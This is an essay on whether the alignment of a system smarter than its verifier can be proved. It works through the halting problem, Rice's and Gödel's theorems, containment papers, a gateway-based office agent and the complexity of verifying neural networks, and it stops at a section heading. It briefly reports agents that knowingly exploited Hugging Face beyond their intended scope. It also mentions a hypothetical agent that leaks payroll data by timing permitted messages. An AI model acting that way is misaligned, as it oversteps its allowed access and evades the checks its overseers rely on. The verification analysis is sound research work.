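# Can the alignment of a system smarter than its verifier be proved, and what follows if it cannot?

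## What would have to be proved, and by whom?

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that act as the people responsible for them intend. Developers mostly judge alignment by testing a system in many situations and observing what it does. For some other software, computer scientists have a stricter method called formal verification, in which they prove mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement on every input it could receive. People have long asked whether anyone could do the same for an AI system, and the question gets harder when the system is more capable than whoever has to check it.

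Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, illustrates the difference between testing and proof with a sorting program. Programmers trust such a program because they can prove that it puts every list in order, and no number of correctly sorted lists could prove that. Untested cases are a serious worry with AI systems, because search processes can find solutions that nobody thought to test for. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, recall an experiment in which a genetic algorithm had to make an oscillator. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed this. Soares and Fallenstein argue that where a mistake could be catastrophic, developers need to understand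 precisely what problem the system has to solve and why this particular system will solve it.

### The office agent

Take a program that reads a company's mail, drafts documents and sends files. The company has one firm requirement: the agent must never send data outside an approved list of addresses. Call the list L. Then the requirement is:

*For every input x, and every message m that the agent sends on input x, the address of m is on L.*

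A specification is a precise statement of required behaviour, like the one above. The verifier is the person, program or institution that must decide whether the agent meets the specification. Here, that is the company's security team and the software it uses. The prover supplies a proof or argument for the verifier to check, and could be the firm that sold the agent, a more capable AI system, or the agent itself.

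The two roles are worth keeping apart because finding a proof may take years and a good deal of talent, while checking one can be mechanical. The proof must be in a formal system, meaning a set of axioms with fixed rules of inference. An algorithm can then decide whether any finite sequence of formulas is a proof, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*. So the security team could accept a proof that none of its members could have found, even if they don't trust the prover.

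The address rule concerns a semantic property, meaning a property of what a program does on its inputs. Properties of how the code is written, by contrast, are often easy to check. For example, anyone can find out whether a program has fewer than ten thousand lines by counting them.

Nobody could check a proof of "the agent acts as its owners intend" as it stands, because the statement doesn't specify what counts as their intention. Suppose an employee tells the agent to send a contract to a new client by noon, and the client's address is not on L. The address rule clearly forbids sending it, but what the owners intend is much less clear. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. Here the instruction was to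 send the contract, but the broader goal might be to win the client or to keep contracts confidential. Unless somebody specifies beforehand which intention counts, people can describe almost any bad result as unintended afterwards.

Großmann also mentions a real case, an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and classed it as a misalignment incident. One agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but went on anyway, reasoning that the task was otherwise impossible and that its peers were doing the same. Calling this misalignment requires a judgement about what people had intended, whereas one could check whether the agents had also broken an address rule by looking at the traffic log.

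A proof of the address rule covers only that rule. An agent could comply with it and still delete every file in the company or send the payroll to the wrong person on the list. Soares and Fallenstein similarly argue that existing verification techniques could show that a "smart" drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but that verifying an artificial general who has to run a whole war would be a very different problem. The general has more autonomy and more room for unexpected plans, and nobody has a short list of rules that defines good generalship.

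### Every program, or this one

Much of the pessimism about proving alignment goes back to a theorem Alan Turing published in 1937. He proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. This task is called the halting problem.

A question about a class of cases is decidable if one algorithm always halts and answers every case correctly. No such algorithm exists for whether programs halt, so halting is undecidable. Rice's theorem extends this limit to every semantic property that some programs have and others lack, including the address rule. Undecidability applies to the class as a whole, and some individual cases can still be proved. For example, a one-line proof shows that a program whose only instruction is to print a word and stop does halt. For a single statement, such as "this agent never writes to an address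 outside L", the useful question is whether it is provable, meaning that it has a proof from stated axioms.

People easily infer that no particular system can be verified from the fact that no algorithm can verify every program. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) defines a "universal alignment verifier" as an algorithm that decides, for any program, whether its behaviour has the required safety property. No such algorithm exists. But Gumbau Mezquita grants that a verifier can check one fixed, finite system at one moment. The paper's claim that nobody can lastingly certify a general AI depends on the further premise that such a system keeps modifying itself.

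A company that wants a proof can choose a design that makes one easy. Suppose the office agent consists of a large language model M, which proposes messages, and a small gateway G, which sends each proposed message if its address is on L and discards it otherwise. Every message that leaves has passed through G, and G sends only messages with addresses on L, so every message that leaves has an address on L. This proof holds whether M is a simple autocomplete program or the most capable system in the world, so the security team would not have to understand M.

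The argument assumes that M has no other route to the network, that M cannot alter G or L, and that the hardware behaves as described. A very capable M might be good at making one of these assumptions false. That is a reason to examine them carefully, and perhaps to prove them too, but it doesn't show that no proof exists.

By contrast, a team might receive an arbitrary agent from a vendor, in which code throughout the program can open network connections. This agent may also be safe, but the team has no structure to base a proof on, and Turing's and Rice's results mean that no general-purpose tool will work for every agent a vendor might deliver.

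### What Gödel's theorems leave unproved

Kurt Gödel's two incompleteness theorems of 1931 apply to any formal system F that is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its negation) and strong enough for a certain amount of elementary arithmetic. The first theorem is that there are statements in the language of F that F can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that F cannot prove its own consistency.

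Neither theorem establishes that some truths are unprovable in an absolute sense, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy this is a common misunderstanding. Provability is always relative to a system. A statement with no proof in F has a proof in some other system, trivially so in the one that adds the statement to F as an axiom. What matters is whether anybody has good reason to believe the extra axiom. Some weaker theories escape the theorems altogether: the arithmetic of addition without multiplication is complete, and so is the standard first-order theory of the real numbers. (Logicians also call a single statement "undecidable" in F when F neither proves nor refutes it. That is a different use of the word from Turing's, which applies to classes of questions.)

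A contrived version of the office agent shows how this can affect a safety proof. The agent spends its idle time searching for a contradiction among the theorems of F, and mails the payroll to a stranger if it finds one. Otherwise it behaves impeccably. If F is consistent, the agent never breaks the address rule. But a proof in F that it never breaks the rule would amount to a proof in F that F is consistent, and by the second theorem there isn't one. The agent is therefore safe, but a verifier working in F cannot prove it. Gumbau Mezquita is right that such cases exist. It's less clear that they should trouble the company, which can decline to buy an agent with this routine and ask for the one with the gateway.

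### Sound, complete and tractable

In that refusal, the verifier rejected a system that was in fact safe. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what one wants from a verifier. A verifier is called sound if it never approves a system that fails the specification, and complete if it never rejects a system that meets it. A check is tractable if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system, so that doubling the size multiplies the time by a roughly constant factor. The running time of an exponential check can double with each extra bit of input.

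Any two of these are easy to get if one doesn't care about the third:

| Verifier | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects every agent | Soundness, tractability | Completeness: it turns away the good agents too |
| Approves every agent | Completeness, tractability | Soundness: it lets the leaky agents through |
| Runs the agent on every possible input and looks at each address | Soundness, completeness | Tractability |

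The exhaustive verifier in the last row works only if the agent accepts finitely many inputs, always finishes, and gives the same response to the same input. Even then, there are too many inputs to check in practice. If a request can be 1,000 characters long and each character can be any of 100 symbols, there are 10^2000 possible requests of that length alone.

Agarwal argues that for broad classes of AI systems, with requirements that cover open-ended inputs, no verifier can have all three properties. A toy example in the paper shows that the scope of this result depends on what the verifier can inspect. Each system has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1. It takes a number x in the same range and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 and one with θ = 0.06 give the same answer except when x is between those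 two values, so a verifier that only tries inputs, and never tries one in that gap, cannot tell the aligned system from the misaligned one. Agarwal bases one of the paper's two impossibility theorems on this pattern. But a verifier that can read θ can simply compare it with 0.05, which makes it sound, complete and tractable for the whole class. The theorem is therefore stated more broadly than its proof supports, because the proof covers only black-box checks, which see inputs and outputs, and not white-box checks, which can also read the code or weights. White-box access is still not enough by itself to verify real networks, because they have billions of parameters that are far harder to interpret than θ.

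A company choosing an office agent needs its verifier to be sound, but it can tolerate incompleteness as long as the verifier approves at least one agent that does the job. A developer who knows how the verifier works can design an agent for it to approve. Incompleteness is a much bigger problem when the verifier has to judge a system that someone else has already built for other purposes, without planning for proof.

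### Smarter in what respect?

"Smarter than its verifier" can mean at least three things, and an agent can be ahead of its verifier in one and behind in the others.

The system may have more computing power than its verifier. If the office agent runs in a data centre and the security team has a laptop, the team cannot replay the agent's work, let alone test the agent on every input. Results about the running time of verification bear on this gap. A prover can sometimes narrow it by doing the long search itself and handing over a proof short enough for the laptop to check.

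The agent may instead be better at finding strategies that the verifier would not think of. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge faced this problem when he tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence, and his editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* gives a clearer example, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict its exact moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers therefore gave up the ability to foresee the moves, but they still knew that it would try to win. These are separate pieces of knowledge. If another machine picked each move at random, with exactly the probabilities that an observer would have assigned to Deep Blue's move in that position, the observer's forecast for the next move would be the same for both machines, but the forecast for the end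 of the game would be completely different.

So unpredictable actions do not rule out a proof. The security team needn't know which messages the agent will send in order to know that their addresses will be on L, because the specification covers all possible messages. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says that an agent designing its own successor must likewise approve the design without knowing the successor's exact actions.

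A system can satisfy its specification and still do harm through a strategy nobody foresaw. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of an eleventh-century person who sees a sketch of an air conditioner but cannot recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they don't know the relevant physics. Similarly, an office agent might encode the payroll in the timing of permitted messages, so that an outsider watching the traffic could read it without the agent breaking the address rule. Very simple domains are safer. A person who knows the basic strategies of tic-tac-toe can draw against a perfect player, as long as that player can act only on the board. This kind of advantage depends on how well the specification and the world model behind it (the formal description of the environment, used to predict what actions will cause) match the actual office, and no theorem of Turing's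 or Gödel's measures that advantage.

Finally, the agent may reason from stronger axioms, an advantage that has little to do with speed or cleverness. A slow program working in standard set theory can prove things that a supercomputer restricted to elementary arithmetic never will, such as the consistency of elementary arithmetic. If the agent's proof uses an axiom from outside the team's own system, the team's software can confirm that each step follows, but it can't confirm that the axiom is true. The team then has a guarantee only on the condition that the axiom is true.

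Gödel's second incompleteness theorem poses a problem even when the verifier is as capable as the system it verifies. Soares and Fallenstein describe a natural argument for a system to make about its successor, which is that the successor reasons much as it does, its own reasoning is sound, and therefore the successor's reasoning is sound. In a formal system strong enough for arithmetic, relying on such an argument leads to inconsistency. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, model the difficulty with agents that approve the construction of other agents very similar to themselves.

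Turing's halting theorem, which people cite most often against the possibility of proof, doesn't involve any of these advantages. It applies to every algorithm that might serve as a verifier, however long the algorithm runs, and the programs that defeat a verifier need no intelligence. It can be hard to determine whether even a simple loop halts, such as one that tests whole numbers in order and stops at the first with some unusual property.

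## Do the halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out a proof?

The exact form of Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns partial computable functions, as Gumbau Mezquita sets out. These are the functions that programs compute, including programs that never finish on some inputs. A set P of these functions is non-trivial if it contains at least one of them but not all. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine, for any non-trivial P, whether the function computed by each program belongs to P.

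The office agent's address rule is a property of this kind, if the messages that a program sends count as its output. The proof for this case needs only a very short program. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program W with two instructions:

1. Run T on I in a sandbox, where T can compute but cannot send anything.
2. When T stops, mail the payroll to an address that is not on L.

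If T halts on I, W breaks the address rule. Otherwise, W never reaches its second instruction, so it obeys the rule. Suppose a verifier V always finished and correctly determined whether a program breaks the rule. We could then find out whether T halts on I by writing W and giving it to V, without running W. Since T and I could be any program and input, V would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, so V cannot exist.

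The general theorem follows from the same trick. Consider a program that loops for ever on every input. If it lacks the property in question, choose some program g that has the property; if it has the property, choose a g that lacks it. Then let W run T on I and afterwards behave like g. A verifier for the property could tell W apart from the looping program exactly when T halts. (For the address rule, the looping program obeys and the payroll mailer plays the part of g.)

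None of this rules out a verifier that is sound but incomplete. For example, if the security team approves only agents that send everything through the gateway G, it will always reject W. That rejection is a mistake only when T runs forever.

### From the payroll to superintelligence

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program R and input D, whether running R on D will harm humans. The proof uses a program, HaltHarm(T, I), that runs T on I and then calls a subroutine named HarmHumans(), so it harms people if and only if T halts. An algorithm that could always detect harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The theorem is correct, and mathematically it is Rice's theorem with a new example.

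Extending results about arbitrary programs to a superintelligence requires further assumptions. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and otherwise lets it act. They assume that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate any other program, that its input can encode any program, and that its language includes HarmHumans() as an operation. From these assumptions they conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

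Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) kept the proof but qualified the conclusion in the version they published under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. They now say that people can predict whether some programs halt, and that the result rules out only a single algorithm for every instance of containment. In practice, they write, the best case is an arbitrarily small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. The kind of error matters a lot, because the errors can all be rejections of harmless machines, as with the team that insists on a gateway, and then no harmful machine is approved.

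Alfonseca and colleagues also state Rice's theorem too broadly, as covering any property that some Turing machines have and others lack. Having at most 100 states is such a property, but it isn't semantic, and it is easy to check. They also argue that formal verification is useless for superintelligence because it works only for restricted classes of programs and inputs. A superintelligence, they say, would run code in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any algorithm) and take the state of the world as its input. But many programs in Turing-complete languages are easy to verify, and the proof about the gateway puts no limit on what M reads.

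The busy beaver problem shows what undecidability can be like in practice. An n-state busy beaver is a Turing machine with n states that starts on a blank tape, eventually halts, and leaves as many marks as any such machine can. No algorithm can identify busy beavers for every n. In 2021 people knew the answer only for fewer than five states. The five-state record, set in 1989, was 4,098 marks after 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 other machines seemed to run forever and nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof, which showed that the 1989 record was the maximum. So mathematicians could solve the five-state case even though no algorithm solves the general problem. The proof came 35 years after the record, for machines vastly simpler than any modern AI system, although nobody had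 designed those machines to be easy to understand.

### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

Many press reports presented the 2021 paper as refuting the whole idea of safe advanced AI. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge objected in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers routinely predict some of what a specific piece of code will do, and they can write the code to make this easier.

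I think the distinction is right, but CSER is a little too relaxed about how rare the hard cases are.

 They write that it takes deliberate effort to produce a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Yet nobody knows whether the following loop stops for every starting number: halve the number if it is even, otherwise triple it and add one, and stop at 1. (This may only be very hard to prove, and not impossible in principle.)

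Alfonseca and colleagues also anticipated the reply, since their assumption lets one particular machine represent all programs. They have a point. HaltHarm is a single fixed program, but it accepts any pair (T, I) as input, and no algorithm can decide for every input whether HaltHarm will do harm. So undecidability can apply to a particular machine if someone wants a separate prediction for each input.

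HaltHarm is so awkward, though, because it does harm when the simulated program halts. Being able to simulate other programs would not by itself make it so. Suppose the office agent's model M may run any program in a sandbox, for any length of time. M can then simulate every Turing machine, and its code may contain an instruction to mail the payroll to a stranger. But every message still has to pass through G, so the agent never writes to an address outside L, and the proof is as short as before. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on the same separation between computing and acting in their proof, where T cannot hurt anyone because it has no contact with the outside world.

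Their control strategy also has to decide, before letting R run, whether it will do harm. The gateway requires no such forecast, because G checks each message when M tries to send it. This works only for harm that G can recognise in a message, and most harm to humans isn't like that. But that is a difficulty in specifying harm, and it plays no part in the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, which represents harm as a labelled subroutine.

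CSER's own answer to the rejoinder is that engineers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. It notes that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people choose what to work on for reasons. Developers would give up a lot by following this advice, since agents that write and run their own code are useful. The gateway suggests they don't have to, at least for requirements that can be enforced at the system's boundary. CSER also grants that AI systems may be unpredictable in practice simply because they are complex, and considers this a great potential source of risk.

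### Safe, but with no proof

Even one specific program can lack a proof, as with the agent that mails out the payroll if it finds a contradiction in the verifier's formal system F. The simplest version of this agent, C, checks every possible proof in F, one after another, and mails out the payroll if any of them ends in 0 = 1.

If F is consistent, C is safe, but F cannot prove it. F can prove that if there is a proof of 0 = 1 in F, C will eventually reach it and send the mail. So if F could also prove that C never sends the mail, it could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

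A verifier who adds the axiom "F is consistent" can prove C safe in a few lines, and anyone willing to rely on F presumably believed that axiom already. But the stronger system, if it is consistent, cannot prove the safety of a similar program that searches for contradictions among the stronger system's own theorems.

Rice's theorem leads to a more general version of this. If a program breaks the address rule on some input, running it on more and more inputs for longer and longer will eventually reveal the breach. Suppose F proved only true statements and proved every safe program safe. Then a verifier could search for a breach and a proof of safety in parallel, and one of the searches would always succeed. That would decide the address rule for every program, which Rice's theorem rules out. So if the verifier uses a system that proves only true statements, there are safe programs that the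 system can't prove safe.

Neither argument gives reason to think that a useful office agent is among them. If F is consistent, C sends no messages, just like a program that does nothing, yet F easily proves the idle program safe. So whether a proof exists can depend on a program's code and not only on its behavior.

### Building from proven parts

This is a reason to design for proof from the start, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues recommend in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They develop the argument further in a journal article, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They represent human values by a judge function J, a program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false, and show that no verifier V can decide for every model whether J would accept all its outputs. Their informal argument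 uses a model M′ that contains a copy of V and runs it on M′'s own code. If the verdict is "aligned", M′ produces an output that J rejects, and if it is "misaligned", M′ produces one that J accepts, so V is wrong either way.

On real computers, which have finite memory, this argument works only if M′ has at least the resources V needs, because M′ must be able to run V. It therefore doesn't rule out a verifier on a much larger machine, which could in principle work through every state of the smaller one. Melo and colleagues point out that checking the larger machine would take a still larger one, and so on. So, unlike in Turing's original theorem, it matters here whether the system has more computing power than its verifier.

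Melo and colleagues propose starting with a finite set of components that have been proved aligned, and combining them only by operations that preserve alignment. This works well for halting, because each layer of a neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a finite stack of layers always finishes. Other properties may be harder to preserve. Suppose one component of the office agent publishes names next to staff numbers, and another publishes staff numbers next to salaries. Neither reveals what anybody earns, but together they do. Melo and colleagues leave the application to large language models for future work, and acknowledge that they are restating established theorems.

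They also suggest a filter, a more general version of the gateway. The system runs J on each output and substitutes a harmless default whenever J rejects one. The filtered system always satisfies J, so the hard part, as they acknowledge, is defining J. J also checks only one output at a time, which is a problem when a developer runs the model in a loop as an agent, because the agent's outputs can do damage in combination.

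Melo and colleagues argue that every AI system should be certain to halt, and claim that this makes its alignment decidable, but halting alone isn't enough. Suppose a variant of W receives an email n characters long and runs T on I for n steps. If T has stopped by then, the variant mails the payroll to a stranger. Otherwise it files the email. This program always halts, but it breaks the address rule on some email if and only if T halts on I. So no algorithm can decide whether any given program obeys the rule, even if the program is certain to halt.

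The exhaustive check that Melo and colleagues describe works because they also fix the length of the input. For an input of k bits, the check must try 2^k possibilities, which they admit is intractable. A fixed cap on the number of steps would work in place of a fixed input length, since a program that stops within a million steps can read at most a million characters. They propose such a cap, in the form of a global counter.

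The article also proposes a utility function in which the penalty for continuing eventually exceeds any possible reward. This guarantees halting only if the system maximises that function. Getting a trained system to pursue the objective its developers wrote down is the problem of inner alignment, which the article set out to address. A counter outside the model avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's objectives.

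A system also doesn't need to halt to be safe. A mail gateway should run for years, and we can prove that it never forwards a message to the wrong address by reasoning about one message at a time. If M gets stuck in a loop, the gateway has nothing to send, so the guarantee still holds.

### Does finiteness help?

Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting AI to finite, halting machines doesn't make verification possible. The objection rests on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure, meaning every finite collection of objects with relations among them. It follows that no algorithm can decide whether a given sentence is true in every finite structure.

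The proof again uses the halting problem. The complete record of a finished computation is a finite structure whose objects are moments and positions on the tape. For any Turing machine, one can write a sentence that describes such a record ending in the machine's halting state. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence if and only if the machine halts. The sentence's negation is therefore true in every finite structure if and only if the machine runs for ever, and no algorithm can list all the machines that run for ever.

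Gumbau Mezquita treats the finite structures as possible hardware configurations, so no algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds for all of them. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a self-modifying AGI needs a guarantee that covers every configuration, because it might turn itself into any of them.

But Melo and colleagues never claimed that much. Their check covers one machine of known size, while Trakhtenbrot's theorem quantifies over structures of every size. The theorem rules out a method that works for every logical sentence, but even a company that wanted a guarantee for all sizes would need it for only one design and one requirement. The gateway proof, for instance, holds however much memory M has. The objection would be stronger against a machine that keeps rewriting itself. The computation needed to check even one finite machine is also a serious problem.

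Gumbau Mezquita combines Trakhtenbrot's theorem with Rice's and Gödel's to argue that no verifier for general AI is sound, complete and tractable. The argument is meant to cover every case. Rice's and Gödel's theorems limit a verifier that works over an unbounded domain, while one that works over a bounded domain cannot issue a universal certificate. The conclusion is right if the verifier must handle every system, but the argument doesn't show that an unbounded domain prevents a proof about one system. M could propose infinitely many messages, and a few lines of proof cover them all. A company that is about to switch on a particular machine doesn't need a universal certificate.

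### Is perfect alignment mathematically impossible?

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) go further than any of these papers. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, published in *PNAS Nexus*, they claim to prove mathematically that misalignment is inevitable, and recommend relying on a diversity of competing AI systems instead. King's College London, the university of senior author Hector Zenil, also describes perfect alignment as mathematically impossible in its announcement, *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026).

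The central proof is in Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues' *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution*. For any Turing machine and input, they describe an agent that simulates the machine. The agent's outputs oscillate for as long as the simulation runs and become constant once it ends, so they converge if and only if the machine halts. It follows that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether its outputs will converge. That is a theorem, but several other steps in the argument are not:

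| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Strong enough consistent formal systems are incomplete, and halting is undecidable | Theorems of Gödel and Turing |
| No algorithm decides convergence for every agent | Theorem, if agents can run without limit |
| A general AI must be computationally universal | Assumption |
| It will therefore meet unprovable propositions and behave unpredictably | Unproved |
| Convergence is undecidable for any given language-model agent | Does not follow |
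| Misalignment is inevitable | Does not follow |
| Steering an AI is impossible | Does not follow |

The assumption about universality is plausible. In an earlier preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) defend it by noting that systems limited to the arithmetic of addition are predictable but too weak for general intelligence. They reason that a universal system will come across propositions it cannot prove, fall back on heuristics, and so become unpredictable. Gödel's theorem establishes that such propositions exist, but not that an agent's safety will depend on one. For example, an office agent that can't settle a question of arithmetic can reply that it doesn't know, and send the reply to an address on L.

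The supplement extends the result from the specially constructed agents to "any LLM AI agent" in a parenthesis, with no further argument. But an agent that gives the same answer to everything converges, and proving this takes one line. The agents in the paper's experiments wrote at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) per comment, and each debate lasted at most 50 comments or 45 minutes. These limits guaranteed that every debate would end, so proving it didn't require solving the halting problem.

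Convergence is also different from alignment. An agent could settle into leaking payroll data every Friday, or keep varying its replies forever without harming anyone. Even if the theorem were about alignment, it would limit what a verifier can find out about agents in general. It would not make any of them misaligned, just as the program C is safe even though F contains no proof that it is.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that steering is impossible by "the same proof working in both directions". But people can often control a system's output without being able to predict what it would have done on its own. For example, someone could add a counter to any agent from their proof, so that after a million steps all its outputs are replaced with the word "stop". The outputs would then converge whether or not the simulated machine halts, and the person who added the counter wouldn't need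 to know whether it does. The experiments in the *PNAS Nexus* article also fit badly with a general impossibility of steering. The article reports that contrarian agents shifted the opinions of open models, and it describes those models as more steerable than proprietary ones.

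## How hard is it to verify a finite neural network?

A neural network on a real computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits and accepts inputs up to a fixed size. It has finitely many possible inputs, so a program that tried them all would eventually finish with the right answer. Agarwal accepts that undecidability doesn't apply to the language models that companies deploy, because they have finite precision and a fixed context window (the most text a model can read at once).

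Trying every input is infeasible even for tiny networks. A network with five inputs, each a 32-bit number, has up to 2^160 (about 10^48) possible inputs. A computer that tried a trillion of them per second would need more than 10^28 years to try them all. A practical verifier has to check many inputs at once by analyzing the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

### Counterexamples are easy to check

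Complexity theory classifies problems by how much work they take as they get bigger. Three of its terms matter here:

- NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- coNP-complete problems are the hardest in the mirror-image class, where every "no" has such a certificate.
- EXPSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

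Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete or coNP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This belief is usually written P ≠ NP. EXPSPACE-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Each unit in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Strictly, the NP-complete question is whether some input violates the property. Anyone can confirm a violation by running the network on that input. The question of whether every input satisfies the property is coNP-complete, and no one knows of a kind of short, easily checked proof that would work for every safe network.

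A test set from this year's competition for verification tools shows where the hardness comes from. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how to turn a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. The network gets one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and has two outputs. One way to build it is as follows:

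1. For the clause "a or b or not c", add a unit that computes ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)). This is 0 if at least one of the three parts holds and 1 if none does.
2. Let the first output be 1 minus the sum of these units. It reaches 1 only if every clause holds.
3. To exclude values such as 0.5, let the second output be the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs x. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1, and positive in between.

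The 3-SAT puzzle has a solution if and only if some input makes the network's first output at least 1 and its second at most 0. So a fast method for verifying every ReLU network would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and 3-SAT is NP-complete.

Unlike Rice's theorem, this result doesn't cover every non-trivial semantic property. For example, one run of the network is enough to check whether its output is positive when all inputs are 0. Agarwal's claim that *any* non-trivial alignment property is NP-hard to decide for these networks is therefore too broad.

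### Transformers and very long texts

Modern language models are transformers, networks in which each position in a text can draw on information from other positions through a mechanism called attention. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study a simplified kind in which each position attends only to the highest-scoring position. They prove that it is EXPSPACE-complete to decide whether such a transformer accepts at least one text, and also whether two of them accept the same texts.

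The proof depends on how much a small transformer can check. For example, a text can count in binary from 0000 to 1111, with a letter after each number and a separator after each letter: 0000a#0001b#0010a#, and so on. At each separator, the transformer attends to the previous separator and checks that the number has gone up by one. If the numbers have n bits, the shortest text the transformer accepts contains 2^n numbers, although the transformer's size grows only polynomially with n.

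Bergsträßer and colleagues then treat a longer text as a grid in which each row is one such count. Attention compares each cell with its neighbour in the row and with the cell above it. A grid like this can record a computation that uses 2^n memory cells, so the shortest accepted text can have at least 2^(2^n) symbols, a number with 309 digits when n = 10.

No deployed model could read a text of that length. If the context window is fixed, any text that makes the model misbehave is short enough to check by running the model on it, so finding one is back in NP, provided the window's length counts towards the size of the problem. The EXPSPACE result therefore has little bearing on a particular model with a fixed window, though NP-complete problems are still hard. Bergsträßer and colleagues also leave open how far the result extends to the attention in ordinary language models, which blends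 information from many positions.

The difficulty of verification also depends on numerical precision. Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Sälzer and colleagues that verification is undecidable for some transformers whose numbers are finite but may have any number of digits. It becomes decidable if the number of digits is fixed. Some restrictions on attention also make verification easier, and Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot encode such large counters.

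### Why 2^300 patterns need not take forever

For any given input, each ReLU unit is either on or off. A network with 300 units therefore has up to 2^300 activation patterns, about 2 × 10^90. Within one pattern the network computes a linear function, which is easy to check, but no computer could go through all the patterns.

People have nevertheless verified networks of this size. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each have 300 units in six layers. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks in the 2026 competition, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. In the original experiments, some of these questions took days, and some runs never finished.

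One reason is that most of the patterns never occur. An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs. Each of the 50 units in the first layer switches on or off across a flat surface in the input space, and 50 flat surfaces cut a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 pieces. Each later layer cuts every piece into at most that many smaller pieces, so the whole network has at most 2,369,936^6 patterns, or about 2 × 10^38. That is still far too many to check one by one, but a tool can rule out huge groups at once.

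Here is how that works for a network with two units, which computes

*f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)*

for x between 0 and 2. The requirement is that f(x) never exceeds 1.5. A quick method called interval bound propagation works out the range of each unit separately. The first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so f(x) lies between −1 and 2. This is true but not precise enough to prove the requirement. The tool therefore considers two cases. If the second unit is off, x is at most 1 and f(x) = x. If it is on, f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. Either way f(x) is at most 1, and the tool has proved the requirement for every x in the range. The most successful tools in the competition combine more refined bounds with this kind of splitting.

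Großmann rightly describes the complexity results as worst-case results, which don't make every restricted system hard to verify. But hard cases do occur in practice. For one of the competition's test sets, researchers trained six image classifiers with methods meant to make them provably robust. They ran a leading tool on 60,000 questions about these classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. It timed out on 2,994, or almost 5 per cent, and the classifier with the highest timeout rate reached 14 per cent.

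Networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network to make it harder to verify without changing the function it computes. It turns units that were always on or always off into units that can switch. So a developer's choices can make verification harder or easier even if the network's behaviour stays the same.

### What the tools can handle in 2026

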